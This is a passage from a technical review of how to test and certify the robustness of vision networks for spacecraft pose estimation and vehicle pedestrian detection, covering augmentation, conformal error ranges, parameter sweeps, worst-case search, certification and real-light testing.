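Legrand and colleagues report that randomising the appearance cut the score by 35 per cent on lightbox and 57 per cent on sunlamp, though their table gives 64 per cent for sunlamp. Both comparisons start from photographs of the mock-up, which a mission would not have before the approach. With rendered images as the starting point, as in Dolgov's work, the method cut the score by about 20 per cent on lightbox and 38 per cent on sunlamp.

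The 20 per cent gain on lightbox is uncertain. Park and D'Amico's SPNv2, trained on rendered images without a radiance field, scored 0.142 on lightbox, better than the 0.155 in the last row. The new method still does better on sunlamp, where SPNv2 scored 0.230. Legrand and colleagues report no repeated runs, and their results with fewer photographs are uneven. The sunlamp score was 0.297 with 200 photographs, 0.241 with 100 and 0.394 with 50, which suggests that chance differences can be as large as the lightbox gain.

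With their method too, the network did clearly better in the kind of light it had trained on, whether diffuse or sunlamp. When they replaced the 400 diffuse-light photographs with 400 sunlamp ones, the score was 0.096 on other sunlamp images and 0.291 on lightbox images.

The best published lightbox score among these is 0.073, achieved by the team TangoUnchained in the competition that Stanford and ESA held on SPEED+ in 2021 and 2022. ESA's *Pose Estimation 2021* page lists TangoUnchained as the lightbox winner and lava1302 as the sunlamp winner. The score is weak evidence for what augmentation alone can do, because entrants could use the unlabelled test photographs. ESA notes that developers would normally not have such images before deployment. One competition method, described in *Spacecraft Pose Estimation Based on Unsupervised Domain Adaptation and on a 3D-Guided Loss Combination* (2022),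 had the network label the test photographs and then trained it further on those labels.

Results on the mock-up may not carry over to orbit. Park and D'Amico tested SPNv2 on the 25 labelled flight images of Tango, taken with a different camera. The rotation error was 5.2 degrees, slightly lower than on the mock-up, but the position error was 1.57 metres, compared with 0.18 metres on lightbox. Some of the increase in position error may be due to the different camera or distances. Also, 25 images from one mission cover few lighting conditions.

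### Error ranges that hold only for rendered images

An inaccurate estimate does less damage if the system also reports how large the error may be. Split-conformal prediction can add such an error range to any network. The developer runs the trained network on labelled images not used in training and sorts the errors. With nine images, the largest error becomes the range. If a tenth image comes from the same source, each of the ten errors is equally likely to be the largest, so the new error exceeds the range one time in ten.

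In general, with $n$ images and a target coverage of $1-\alpha$, the range is the $k$-th smallest error, where

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

and a new error falls within it with a probability of at least $k/(n+1)$. Dolgov used 1,000 rendered images and a target of 90 per cent, so the range was the 901st smallest error. The guarantee is $901/1{,}001$, or just over 90 per cent.

The proof holds regardless of how good the network is, but it assumes that the new image and the earlier ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Moving from rendered images to photographs breaks that assumption, as does setting an error range from images of daytime streets and using it at night.

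For rotation, the range is the largest angle by which the estimate is supposed to differ from the truth. Dolgov measured the share of images that met it:

| Network | Stated range | New rendered images | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no augmentation | 26° to 31° | 89–90% | 21–27% | 9–13% |
| Fine-tuned, augmentation | 28° to 33° | 91% | 33–38% | 13–15% |
| Frozen, no augmentation | 124° to 132° | 89–90% | 64–71% | 53–59% |
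| Frozen, augmentation | 136° to 138° | 89–91% | 75–76% | 70–71% |

For the fine-tuned networks, ranges set to contain 90 per cent of errors contained only 9 to 15 per cent on sunlamp and 21 to 38 per cent on lightbox. The frozen networks' ranges contained more of the errors because each was so wide that it included about half of all possible orientations, which makes these ranges useless for docking. A fine-tuned network would need a range of about 160 degrees to contain 90 per cent of errors on sunlamp.

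The result shows that a width set on rendered images for the rotation range is wrong for photographs. Dolgov describes this as a model that does not know it is failing, but that claims more than the experiment tested, because the range has the same width for every image and could not have widened for an unusual one. An uncertainty measure calculated for each image might have risen under the lamp, but the study did not include one. We also don't know whether a more accurate network would keep its coverage. Park and D'Amico left the uncertainty of SPNv2's estimates to future work.

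Coverage can be uneven even when the average is correct. For position, the fine-tuned networks without augmentation covered 93 per cent of the nearest fifth of satellites in new rendered images, but 81 per cent of the farthest fifth. On sunlamp images, coverage fell from 58 per cent for the nearest fifth, less than 3.8 metres away, to 0.1 per cent for the farthest fifth, beyond 8.3 metres.

### Adapting the network to unlabelled photographs

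Once photographs of the satellite are available, the system can adjust to them without labels. Dolgov tried this by recalculating $\mu$ and $\sigma$ in the fine-tuned stage from half of each set of photographs, without changing the weights, and then testing on the other half. The rotation error fell for every fine-tuned network, by an average of 0.09 radians on lightbox and 0.16 radians on sunlamp.

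The adjustment also restored some of the networks' ability to judge distance. Under the lamp, they had placed distant satellites much too close. Two of the three augmented networks had larger position errors than a program that always outputs the average position in the training data, about 6 metres straight ahead. After the adjustment, all of them did clearly better than that program.

Coverage barely recovered, reaching 24 to 40 per cent on lightbox and 11 to 20 per cent on sunlamp. The stated range still came from errors on rendered images, and accuracy improved far too little to bring most errors within it. Setting a new range with the same guarantee would require photographs with known poses from the same conditions, which a mission lacks.

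Park and D'Amico went further with SPNv2 and retrained $\gamma$ and $\beta$ during use. Their method trains the network to separate satellite from background more decisively, which requires no labels. After 1,024 photographs, the average rotation error had fallen from 6.5 to 5.6 degrees on lightbox and from 11.1 to 9.6 degrees on sunlamp. But when the same network continued to nearly 8,000 lightbox photographs, its score became worse than before the adjustment. A larger version did not decline this way, but although its average on sunlamp improved, its estimates got worse on many individual images. In orbit, without the true poses, the system could not identify which estimates had become worse.

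## Scoring performance across a range and searching for the worst case

The spacecraft tests measured errors under two kinds of light, with nothing in between. The light around a van changes continuously over a single evening, and the van's camera can sit at any angle within its two-degree limits. A sweep measures the network's performance at steps across such a range. A search program looks for the conditions in which the network does worst. For a few simple transformations, a mathematical proof can cover every value between the steps.

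### Running a sweep

A sweep applies each change to the same set of test images, so any difference in score between steps comes from the change, not the scenes. The van company should take these images from a van, on streets not in the training data. The camera height is then real, and the program only has to simulate the tilt and the light.

A sweep can increase angles in equal steps, such as half a degree. It should increase illuminance in equal ratios, because going from 1 to 2 lux doubles the number of photons, while going from 49 to 50 adds only about 2%. If each value is roughly double the last, seven values cover the night range of 1 to 50 lux. The sweep should continue past the limits in the claim, for example to three degrees of pitch, to show whether performance drops sharply just outside them.

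For image alterations without a natural unit, equal steps in the program's setting can be misleading. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Learning-based Autonomous Steering Using Adversarial Images*, found that most evenly spaced settings of lens distortion gave images resembling the two most severe of their five levels. They instead measured each setting's effect with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two sets of images by the features a standard classifier extracts. They placed steps closer together where a steering network's accuracy changed quickly with this distance. At equal distances, the network was most sensitive to brightness and least sensitive to blur and noise. The distance is useful for spacing the steps, but the results still need labels in degrees or lux.

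The developer first varies one factor at a time, then two at a time. With five factors at seven levels each, single-factor sweeps take 31 tests, counting the nominal condition once. Adding every pair brings the total to 391, while testing every combination would take 16,807. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, by Shen, Li and colleagues, uses four kinds of test set: unaltered images, images with one alteration, images with all nine training alterations combined, and images with alterations absent from training, such as frost. Results for each kind should stay separate, because a good average over all four could come mainly from the alterations used in training.

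For the same reason, the sweep should not reuse the training program. If the company trained on synthetic noise, it can test with noise recorded by the van's camera in a dark room.

The most useful result is a plot of the detection rate against the physical quantity being varied, with the training range and the limits of the claim marked. The company should draw separate curves for near and distant pedestrians, since the detector will probably miss the distant ones first.

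### What the common scores hide

Suppose a detector finds 60, 92, 96, 93 and 89 per cent of pedestrians at pitch angles of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 degrees. With equal weights, the average is 86 per cent, and the worst case is 60 per cent. If the five angles occur in 1, 24, 50, 24 and 1 per cent of vans, the weighted average is 94 per cent, although in one van in a hundred the detector still misses 40 per cent of pedestrians.

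Many papers report the share of nominal performance that a network retains. With $S_0$ for the nominal score and $S_c$ for the score under condition $c$, this is

$$\text{retained share}=\frac{S_c}{S_0}.$$

A pedestrian detector whose detection rate falls from 90 to 80 per cent retains 89 per cent of its performance. One whose rate falls from 70 to 65 per cent retains 93 per cent, so it looks more robust, but it finds fewer pedestrians in both conditions. A developer can also raise the retained share by making the network worse on ordinary images.

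The mean corruption error compares a network's errors with those of a fixed baseline network. For corruption $i$ at severity level $l$, with scores between 0 and 1,

$$\mathrm{CE}_i=\frac{\sum_l (1-S_{i,l})}{\sum_l (1-S^{\text{base}}_{i,l})},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{CE}_i .$$

A lower corruption error is better, and 100 per cent means as many errors as the baseline. This score correctly ranks the first detector above the second, since after the change in conditions the first makes 20 errors per 100 pedestrians and the second makes 35. But averaging over severities can hide a worse result at the hardest level. If the baseline detects 70, 60 and 50 per cent of pedestrians at three increasing severities and another detector detects 85, 65 and 40 per cent, the other detector's corruption error is 92 per cent, which looks like an improvement even though it does worse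 at the hardest level. The score also gives every corruption equal weight, regardless of how often it occurs.

Effective robustness is meant to separate real tolerance from general quality, since networks that do better on ordinary images usually do better on altered ones too. The developer plots the nominal and altered scores of several ordinary networks and fits a line or curve $\beta$ through them. The effective robustness of a new network is its distance above that line:

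$$E=S_c-\beta(S_0).$$

Suppose three ordinary detectors find 80, 85 and 90 per cent of pedestrians by day and 50, 57.5 and 65 per cent at night. A line fitted to these results predicts that a detector finding 88 per cent by day will find 62 per cent at night. If it actually finds 70 per cent, its effective robustness is 8 points. A detector that finds 80 per cent by day and 60 per cent at night would score 10 points, despite being worse in both conditions. Effective robustness also depends on which ordinary detectors are used to fit the line.

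The worst case over a range sounds simpler, but papers use the term for two different quantities. With $h_i(c)$ equal to 1 if the network is right about image $i$ under condition $c$, and 0 otherwise, they are

$$W_{\text{condition}}=\min_{c\in C}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i(c),\qquad W_{\text{image}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{c\in C}h_i(c).$$

$W_{\text{condition}}$ is the score in the single worst condition. $W_{\text{image}}$ is the share of images that the network gets right in every condition. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) uses this stricter version. Figures for $W_{\text{image}}$ will look far worse than those for $W_{\text{condition}}$. For example, if a detector misses a different fifth of the pedestrians at each of five angles, $W_{\text{condition}}$ is 80 per cent and $W_{\text{image}}$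 is zero. $W_{\text{condition}}$ is the right quantity for the van claim because a van's camera has only one angle at a time.

Neither kind of worst case shows how often the bad condition occurs. The lowest of many measured scores also tends to be too low because it is partly due to bad luck, so the company should retest the worst point on new images.

### RoboBEV and the ranking of bird's-eye-view networks

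*Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) presents RoboBEV, a large sweep of this kind. RoboBEV applies eight corruptions at three severity levels to the nuScenes validation images, producing 866,736 images. Four corruptions imitate bright light, darkness, fog and snow, two imitate motion blur and coarse colour, and two remove cameras or frames. Xie and colleagues tested 33 networks, of which 30 use only cameras and three combine cameras with lidar. The severity levels do not correspond to lux or metres of visibility, and no corruption changes a camera's pose.

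All the camera-only detectors did worse on the altered images. The table shows five of them, with scores on the nuScenes detection scale and DETR3D as the baseline:

| Detector | Ordinary images | Mean corruption error | Share retained, mean | Share retained, dark | Share retained, snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 0.422 | 100.0% | 70.8% | 66.0% | 45.3% |
| Sparse4D | 0.544 | 100.0% | 55.0% | 46.2% | 41.5% |
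| BEVFormer (base) | 0.517 | 98.0% | 60.4% | 48.6% | 35.9% |
| SOLOFusion (fusion) | 0.538 | 92.9% | 64.5% | 48.8% | 25.6% |
| BEVerse (smaller version) | 0.467 | 110.7% | 48.6% | 12.7% | 13.8% |

DETR3D retains a much larger share of its performance than Sparse4D, but both average 0.30 on the altered images. Sparse4D retains less only because it scores higher on ordinary images. SOLOFusion has the lowest mean corruption error of all the detectors, but does worse than DETR3D in darkness and snow. BEVerse beats DETR3D on ordinary images, but scores only about 0.06 in the dark.

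Xie and colleagues found that detectors that first estimate depth at each pixel tended to lose more performance than those that do not. Snow and darkness caused the largest depth errors in the one detector whose depth estimates they examined. Pretraining helped against most corruptions of the image itself. In two versions of the detector BEVDet, it raised the share of performance retained in the dark from 29 to 37 per cent, but lowered the share retained in fog from 64 to 55 per cent.

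Adding lidar does not fully protect a system from bad camera images. BEVFusion, which combines the two sensors, scored 0.714 with ordinary images, 0.679 with darkened ones and 0.680 with the images blacked out. The darkened images therefore helped no more than blacked-out ones, and a version trained on lidar alone did slightly better, at 0.693.

How much a corruption changes the pixels is a poor guide to how much it reduces accuracy. Motion blur barely changed the distribution of pixel values but greatly reduced the detectors' accuracy, while brightening and fog shifted the values more and reduced accuracy the least.

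#### Training on the benchmark's own corruptions

Xie and colleagues also trained five detectors on the RoboBEV corruptions. The share of its ordinary-image score that PETR retained on corrupted images rose from 65.0 to 85.6 per cent, but the ordinary-image score itself fell from 0.455 to 0.426. Against the original 0.455, the share would be 80.1 per cent, so about a quarter of the apparent gain comes from the lower ordinary-image score. Xie and colleagues advise against training on these corruptions when RoboBEV is the test, because it would make comparisons of network designs unfair.

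A test on real night images gives a better idea of what such training achieves. FCOS3D, a detector trained only on daytime images, scored 0.387 by day and 0.085 at night. Adding the corruptions to its training raised the night score to 0.125. Xie and colleagues correctly report this as a 45.8 per cent improvement, but the gain closes only 13 per cent of the gap between day and night. Some of that gap may also come from differences between the day and night scenes.

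### Sweeping the sensor's position

RoboBEV does not test the effect of moving a sensor. NVIDIA measured this by running its detector on the simulated drives described earlier and comparing the detected boxes with the simulator's labels for each camera position. The detector was most accurate near the camera position used in training and became less accurate as the cameras moved further away. NVIDIA published example images of vehicles and pedestrians but no accuracy figures, so other developers cannot use the analysis to decide how far a camera can move before the loss of accuracy is unacceptable.

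Scoring performance across a range is mainly useful for choosing what to augment. If a detector lost 1 point when the camera rose by 20 centimetres and 15 points when it tipped down by two degrees, the developer should focus on augmenting pitch.

### Searching between the steps

A sweep can miss a narrow failure between two steps. A finer grid helps, but the number of tests multiplies with every added factor. Random search avoids this. If a network fails on an image in a share $q$ of the range, then $k$ random draws find at least one failure with probability

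$$1-(1-q)^k .$$

If each independent random draw has probability $q=0.05$ of finding a failure, ten draws find at least one 40 per cent of the time and 59 draws do so 95 per cent of the time, however many factors there are. Very small failure regions need many more draws, and an optimised search, which uses earlier results to choose the next test, may do better there.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, compared these methods on image classifiers. They rotated pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10 per cent of their size, using a grid of 775 combinations. An image counted as correct on the grid only if the classifier was right for all 775, so the last column below gives $W_{\text{image}}$:

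| Dataset and training | Unaltered | One random change | All 775 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, random rotations and shifts | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10, worst of ten | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, random rotations and shifts | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet, worst of ten | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

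On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, ordinary augmentation almost eliminated the average loss of accuracy, but the classifier still failed somewhere in the range on 41 per cent of images. On ImageNet, augmentation raised average accuracy by 5 points and worst-case accuracy by only 1.5, and it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 10 points. A developer who tested only random changes would have missed nearly all of the worst-case weakness.

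Training worked much better when each step tried ten random changes to an image and trained on the one with the highest loss. This takes about six times as long as standard training, because finding the worst change requires ten extra runs of the network but only one update. On ImageNet, this method raised worst-case accuracy to 52.8 per cent without lowering accuracy on unaltered images.

The search method also affects how far measured accuracy falls. A gradient search follows the direction in which the loss increases fastest. After 200 steps, it had reduced the standard ImageNet classifier's accuracy to only 63.1 per cent, while ten random tries reduced it to 47.8 per cent. The loss has many small peaks across the range, and the gradient search gets stuck on them. The angles that fool a classifier also lie in separate patches, so a classifier that is right about an image at 5 and 10 degrees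 may still be wrong at 7.

These figures overstate the risk for the van, whose camera tilts by at most two degrees. Engstrom and colleagues filled the empty corners with black or with mirrored pixels, and a classifier trained with one filling did much worse when tested with the other. Any sweep that warps images in software can therefore measure the response to the filling instead of to the angle.

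### Failures inside the training range

Engstrom's ImageNet networks were trained on photographs that favour certain viewpoints, which might explain their failures. Madan, Sasaki and colleagues (2021), in *Small in-distribution changes in 3D perspective and lighting fool both CNNs and Transformers*, avoided this bias by rendering about half a million images in which every camera position and light colour in the stated range was equally likely. Each of 440 object models appeared in 1,000 views with one to four lights. They generated the test images with the same program and settings.

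A standard classifier correctly identified 75 per cent of random test images of object models used in training, and 70 per cent of those of new models. To find failures, Madan and colleagues then started from images the classifier got right and ran an evolutionary search over camera settings. In each round, the program samples a group of slightly different settings, renders an image from each, and keeps the settings that most reduce the classifier's confidence in the right answer. It centres the next group on these and stops at the first error or after 15 rounds.

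The search found an error in over 71 per cent of cases by changing the camera by less than 3.6 per cent. Changing only the lights, by less than 11.6 per cent, produced an error in 33 per cent of cases. The errors showed no clear pattern in camera position, angle or light, so a developer could not have avoided them by excluding one difficult region from the claim.

These conditions were nearly ideal for augmentation, because the training images covered the whole range evenly, with correct geometry and physically simulated light. Even so, training on the range did not ensure good performance throughout it. But a classifier that misclassifies a quarter of random images will usually have some errors close to any given image, so a search is likely to find one. The objects also had plain surfaces and appeared from every side, including upside down. A detector that finds 98 per cent of upright pedestrians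 should have fewer errors close to any given image, though only a search on that detector would show how many.

### A black-box search on driving networks

A black-box search needs only a network's outputs, so it also works on a supplier's detector whose code and weights are secret. *A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies such a search to ten detectors, looking for the worst colour change, motion blur, or scaling and shifting of the images. Each of the six cameras gets its own settings, so scaling and shifting alone have 24 parameters. A grid with only three values for each parameter would need more than 280 billion tests.

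Average precision is a poor target for such a search because it stays constant until an object crosses the matching threshold, then jumps. Wang and colleagues therefore maximise a total distance. For each real object $v$, with $d_v$ for the distance on the ground to the nearest predicted object of the same class and $\tau$ for the matching threshold, the target is

$$L=\sum_v \min(d_v,\tau).$$

The cap at $\tau$ keeps the program from gaining anything by pushing an already lost object further away. The program divides the parameter space into boxes, tests the centre of each, and cuts the most promising boxes into three. It chooses those boxes based on both the result at the centre and how much untested space the box contains.

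With up to 2,000 tests per search, the number of objects that one version of PETR matched correctly fell as follows, from an average of 38.4 on five unaltered frames:

| Alteration | Random search | Optimised search |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 24.4 | 23.2 |
| Scaling and shifting | 19.6 | 14.4 |
| Motion blur | 23.6 | 21.4 |

Random search came close for colour and blur, so a developer can start with it and lose little. Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to earlier results, did better on colour (19.8 matched objects) but took about 55 minutes on average instead of 10.

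The settings the program found also lowered detection performance on other frames. Wang and colleagues searched on two frames in each nuScenes scene and applied the resulting settings to the rest. With scaling and shifting, the detection score of a small BEVFormer network fell from 0.479 to 0.286. Taking the worst of five random settings for each frame lowered it only to 0.338. A setting that harms a whole scene is more worrying than one that harms a single frame, because a bent bracket or a colour fault also persists from frame to frame.

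The alterations are less realistic. Shifting the van camera's image sideways by 10 per cent would correspond to a yaw of about nine degrees near the image centre, far more than the claim allows. Changing the colour of each camera separately could imitate six faulty cameras, but not the light at sunset. BEVDet scored exactly zero under all three alterations. Wang and colleagues contrast this with considerable resistance to RoboBEV's corruptions, but RoboBEV's own table shows no such resistance, since BEVDet retained only about half of its performance under them. Three scores of exactly zero could also point to a fault in the test, so someone should repeat it before drawing conclusions about BEVDet.

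### Proving performance over a whole range

A search can show that a network fails, but finding no failure does not prove that none exists. Certification provides such a proof for one image and one range of changes. The share of test images that a network gets right with a proof is its certified accuracy. For the same network, images and range,

$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ W_{\text{image}}\ \le\ \text{accuracy after a search}.$$

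If a network has a certified accuracy of 40 per cent, and a search for the worst case finds errors on all but 55 per cent of images, its true worst-case accuracy lies between 40 and 55 per cent.

#### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and returns the most common answer. This is slower than classifying the input once, but it comes with a guarantee that small enough changes to the input won't change the answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves a tight guarantee when the alterations are random pixel noise. That guarantee is of little use for changes in lighting or camera angle. A change of size 1 on its scale could alter 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255. Darkening a whole greyscale image from the van's camera by the same 8 levels, which a person would hardly notice, is a change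 of size 40.

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, instead randomise the transformation, for example the rotation angle. If the random angles follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the right class wins with probability at least $p$, the answer cannot change for any rotation smaller than

$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

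where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=1$ degree, a guarantee for two degrees needs $p$ of at least 0.977. The program can only estimate $p$ from samples, so the guarantee comes with a small chance of error. If all of 1,000 copies get the right class, we can say with 99.9 per cent confidence that $p$ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 2.5 degrees. That takes 1,000 runs of the network for a single image, too many for a moving van.

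The formula assumes that rotating by 5 degrees and then by 10 gives the same image as rotating by 15. This is only approximately true on a grid of pixels, because each rotation interpolates between pixels. Fischer and colleagues therefore have to bound the interpolation error. They can bound it for the particular image, which gives a guarantee for that image, or estimate it from other images, which gives a guarantee only for images like those.

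For lighting, *General Lipschitz* (2023) certifies classifiers against transformations such as a brightness shift, and against combinations of them. Clipping causes a problem similar to the one caused by interpolation, because darkening an overexposed image does not restore the lost detail. *GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to more complicated changes, but its certified accuracy is lower for pixelation and most kinds of blur, where two successive changes do not combine into a single change of the same kind. *TSS* (2020) claims the first useful certificates of this type on ImageNet for certain image changes, but reports that making a classifier tolerant to these changes reduces its accuracy on unaltered images.

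*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) lists camera-motion smoothing, which randomises the camera's pose, among the existing methods. For camera shifts, this method needs the scene's geometry, which is feasible to get in a scanned room but much harder to get on a street with moving traffic.

#### Bound propagation

Bound propagation calculates limits on every pixel's value over the whole range of changes, then carries those limits through the network layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the right class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the network's answer cannot change within that range.

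The limits become too wide if the program treats pixels as independent. Suppose one pixel lies between 0.2 and 0.6, another between 0.1 and 0.3, and a unit in the network computes twice the first minus the second. If the pixels vary independently, the result can be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.1. But if both brighten together as the camera turns, the result only runs from 0.3 to 0.9. Limits written as functions of the camera angle preserve this link between the pixels.

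*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) calculates limits on each pixel's value across a range of camera poses. The method uses the same warp formulas as augmentation to write the pixel's value as a function of the pose, then samples that function and fits straight-line limits above and below it. These limits may be wrong between the samples, so the method also calculates how fast the gap between limit and pixel value can change. If a lower limit is too high by 0.01 at one angle and by 0.02 one degree away, and the gap changes by at most 0.1 per degree, then the limit is too high by at most 0.065 anywhere in between. Lowering it by that amount makes it valid for the whole interval, and splitting the interval gives a tighter limit. An ordinary sweep lacks this step because nobody knows a useful limit on how fast a detection rate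 can change with angle.

The warp is exact for rotation, but for a shifted camera Durand and colleagues have to assume a flat subject, such as a road sign or runway, with nothing in front of it. They also assume the lens distortion is known. Compared with earlier work, their method was up to 89 per cent faster and gave limits up to 7 per cent tighter. It also exposed weaknesses to camera motion in standard test networks and in a classifier that detects whether a runway is visible.

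The problems in a current benchmark are far smaller than the van claim would require. In *MetaRoom*, part of *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), verification programs try to prove that a classifier keeps its answer when an indoor camera moves. The networks have four or six convolutional layers, the images are 32 by 56 pixels, and a dense scan of the room supplies the geometry. Typical ranges are a hundredth of a millimetre for shifts and 0.00025 degrees for rotations. The van's range of two degrees is 8,000 times larger, and its images have almost 900 times as many pixels. Larger proofs may be possible, and training can make proofs easier by penalising wide output limits, as the 2026 work on robot policies does. But a proof for a pedestrian detector would need limits on the position and size of every box as well as on its class scores.

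A proof about camera motion also assumes fixed lighting. It models the motion by moving the pixels of one photograph and assumes that each surface keeps its brightness, but on a real street the reflection on a shiny car bonnet shifts as the camera moves. If the company proved that its detector finds a particular pedestrian at noon for every camera pitch within two degrees, it would need a new proof for the same pedestrian at dusk.

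## Testing with real light and physically moved sensors

Sweeps, searches and proofs mostly use images in which a program computed the light or the camera angle. Their results apply to a real street only if a network that tolerates the computed change also tolerates the real one. Two large 2020 studies of image classifiers disagree about how often this is true, mainly because they examined different real changes.

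### Whether synthetic tests predict real results

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers on altered photographs and on seven sets of unaltered ones. One of the seven, ImageNetV2, is a second test set collected by following ImageNet's original procedure. They calculated each classifier's effective robustness, which is its accuracy beyond what its accuracy on the standard ImageNet test set predicts, for both synthetic corruptions and ImageNetV2. Among classifiers with special training or extra data, the correlation between the two was 0.24, so one accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other.

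They found that a classifier's tolerance of altered brightness was one of the better predictors of its results on newly collected photographs, but training on altered brightness did not substantially improve effective robustness on those photographs. Training on much larger and more varied data helped more often, but the gains were small. In the best case, it reduced the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

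Any benefit from augmentation is hard to detect on ImageNetV2, because a model's accuracy on the standard ImageNet test predicts its ImageNetV2 score almost perfectly. That leaves little variation for other factors to explain. The photographs were also not chosen for being dark, noisy or blurred, so there is no obvious reason why training on noise would help.

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, made a closer match. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from the website Flickr and compared classifiers' errors on them with errors on artificially blurred ImageNet images:

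| Training | Error on synthetic blur | Error on real blurry photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65% | 58.7% |
| Speckle noise | 62% | 56.9% |
| AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 45% | 51.7% |
| Adversarial noise | 74% | 71.6% |

The synthetic and real blur tests ranked the study's ten classifiers in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.94. However, the best augmentation cut the error by 20 points on synthetic blur and by only 7 on real blur. A developer could have used the synthetic test to choose a classifier but would have overestimated the improvement almost threefold.

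Hendrycks and colleagues also found that augmentation hardly helped with some real changes. They trained classifiers to recognise types of business from Google Street View images of North American shopfronts taken with a new camera system. On images from the older system, the standard classifier's error rose from 27.2 to 28.6 per cent. With AugMix it rose by the same 1.4 points, from 26.6 to 28.0. On images from France, the error roughly doubled with or without augmentation, presumably because French shopfronts look different. On photographs of clothing with changed viewpoint, zoom, size or occlusion, AugMix raised average precision from 55.1 to 57.3, but it raised the score on ordinary photographs slightly more.

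The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A synthetic test seems to predict a real result when it alters the image in roughly the same way as the real change, as with blur. This fits Mintun and colleagues' finding that augmentation helps most on corruptions similar to the augmentation. An average over many alterations poorly predicts the effect of changes that resemble none of them. Neither study compares one scene under different lamps or moves a camera on its mount, so neither answers the van company's question.

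Dolgov's 2026 spacecraft experiment used real lamps. Photometric augmentation clearly helped under soft panels, but its effect under the sun lamp was unresolved. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) reports broader gains, but only in simulators. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco trained a steering network based on NVIDIA's, then trained it further on new roads with 32 kinds of altered image. The share of test roads it completed rose from 14 to 57 per cent in fog and from 21 to 78 per cent under a starry sky.

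Some of that gain probably has other causes. Success in ordinary conditions also rose, from 64 to 78 per cent, which suggests that the extra roads and training helped. The alterations included artificial fog and snow, so those conditions were not entirely new to the network. The largest reported gain was in the dark, from 5 to 85 per cent, but the 5 looks like a misprint because the seven failures listed beside it imply a success rate of 50 per cent.

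### Recording real streets and moving real cameras

ACDC, a public dataset of driving images from Switzerland, has about 1,000 labelled images for each of night, fog, rain and snow. Each is paired with a photograph of roughly the same place in clear daylight. The buildings and road layout match, though the traffic does not, so comparing day with night involves fewer other differences than comparing unrelated streets. ACDC gives no lux readings and does not vary the camera's mounting, so it can show that a network does worse at night but cannot support a claim stated in lux and degrees.

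The daytime photograph also helps the people who label the night image. Labellers working from a dark image tend to overlook the same pedestrians as the detector, and a pedestrian without a label never counts as a miss. If 100 people are present, the labellers mark 90 and the detector finds 88 of those, its measured detection rate is 98 per cent. Its true rate is 88 per cent if it found none of the other ten. The van company can avoid this error by placing volunteers or dummies at surveyed positions for at least part of the test.

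For sensor pose, developers can use recordings from several vehicles, such as those used in *MV2*, or compare datasets from different companies. Such comparisons usually change the lens, the city and the labelling rules along with the camera's position. The van company can avoid these other changes by fitting nine copies of its camera to one van, each at one of the nine angles in the claim, so that a single drive supplies images from every angle. The test then needs at least 59 pedestrians in each of three light conditions, or 177 in all. Separate drives for each angle would need 1,593.

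One drawback is that all nine results come from the same people, so if those people happen to be easy to see, the results will look better than they should at every angle. The cameras also cannot occupy the same spot. If two of them are 30 centimetres apart, a pedestrian 5 metres away shifts by 60 pixels between their images, which matters little to a detector that finds people anywhere in the picture but would matter to a system that measures distance. The angles need checking too, since a shim only 3.5 millimetres thick under one end of a 10-centimetre bracket tilts the camera by two degrees. That tilt should move a distant mark near the image centre by about 35 pixels.

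The effect of the tilt is easier to measure when both cameras view the same pedestrians. Suppose the level camera finds 30 people that the tilted one misses, and the tilted one finds 10 that the level one misses. If the tilt made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.2 per cent of the time, so the tilt almost certainly harms detection. The calculation leaves out people whom both cameras found or both missed.

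With laboratory lamps, the company can control light in ways it cannot on a street. It can light a dummy at 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 lux in an afternoon, or point a headlamp at the lens from measured angles. Sunlight is harder to imitate. A dummy 4 metres from an ordinary lamp receives 56 per cent more light than one 5 metres away, whereas the sun lights both equally. The SPEED+ team therefore used a lamp with nearly parallel rays, but such a lamp covers only a small area. A laboratory also lacks street features that affect the light, such as wet shop windows and passing buses.

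### Night tests of complete vehicles

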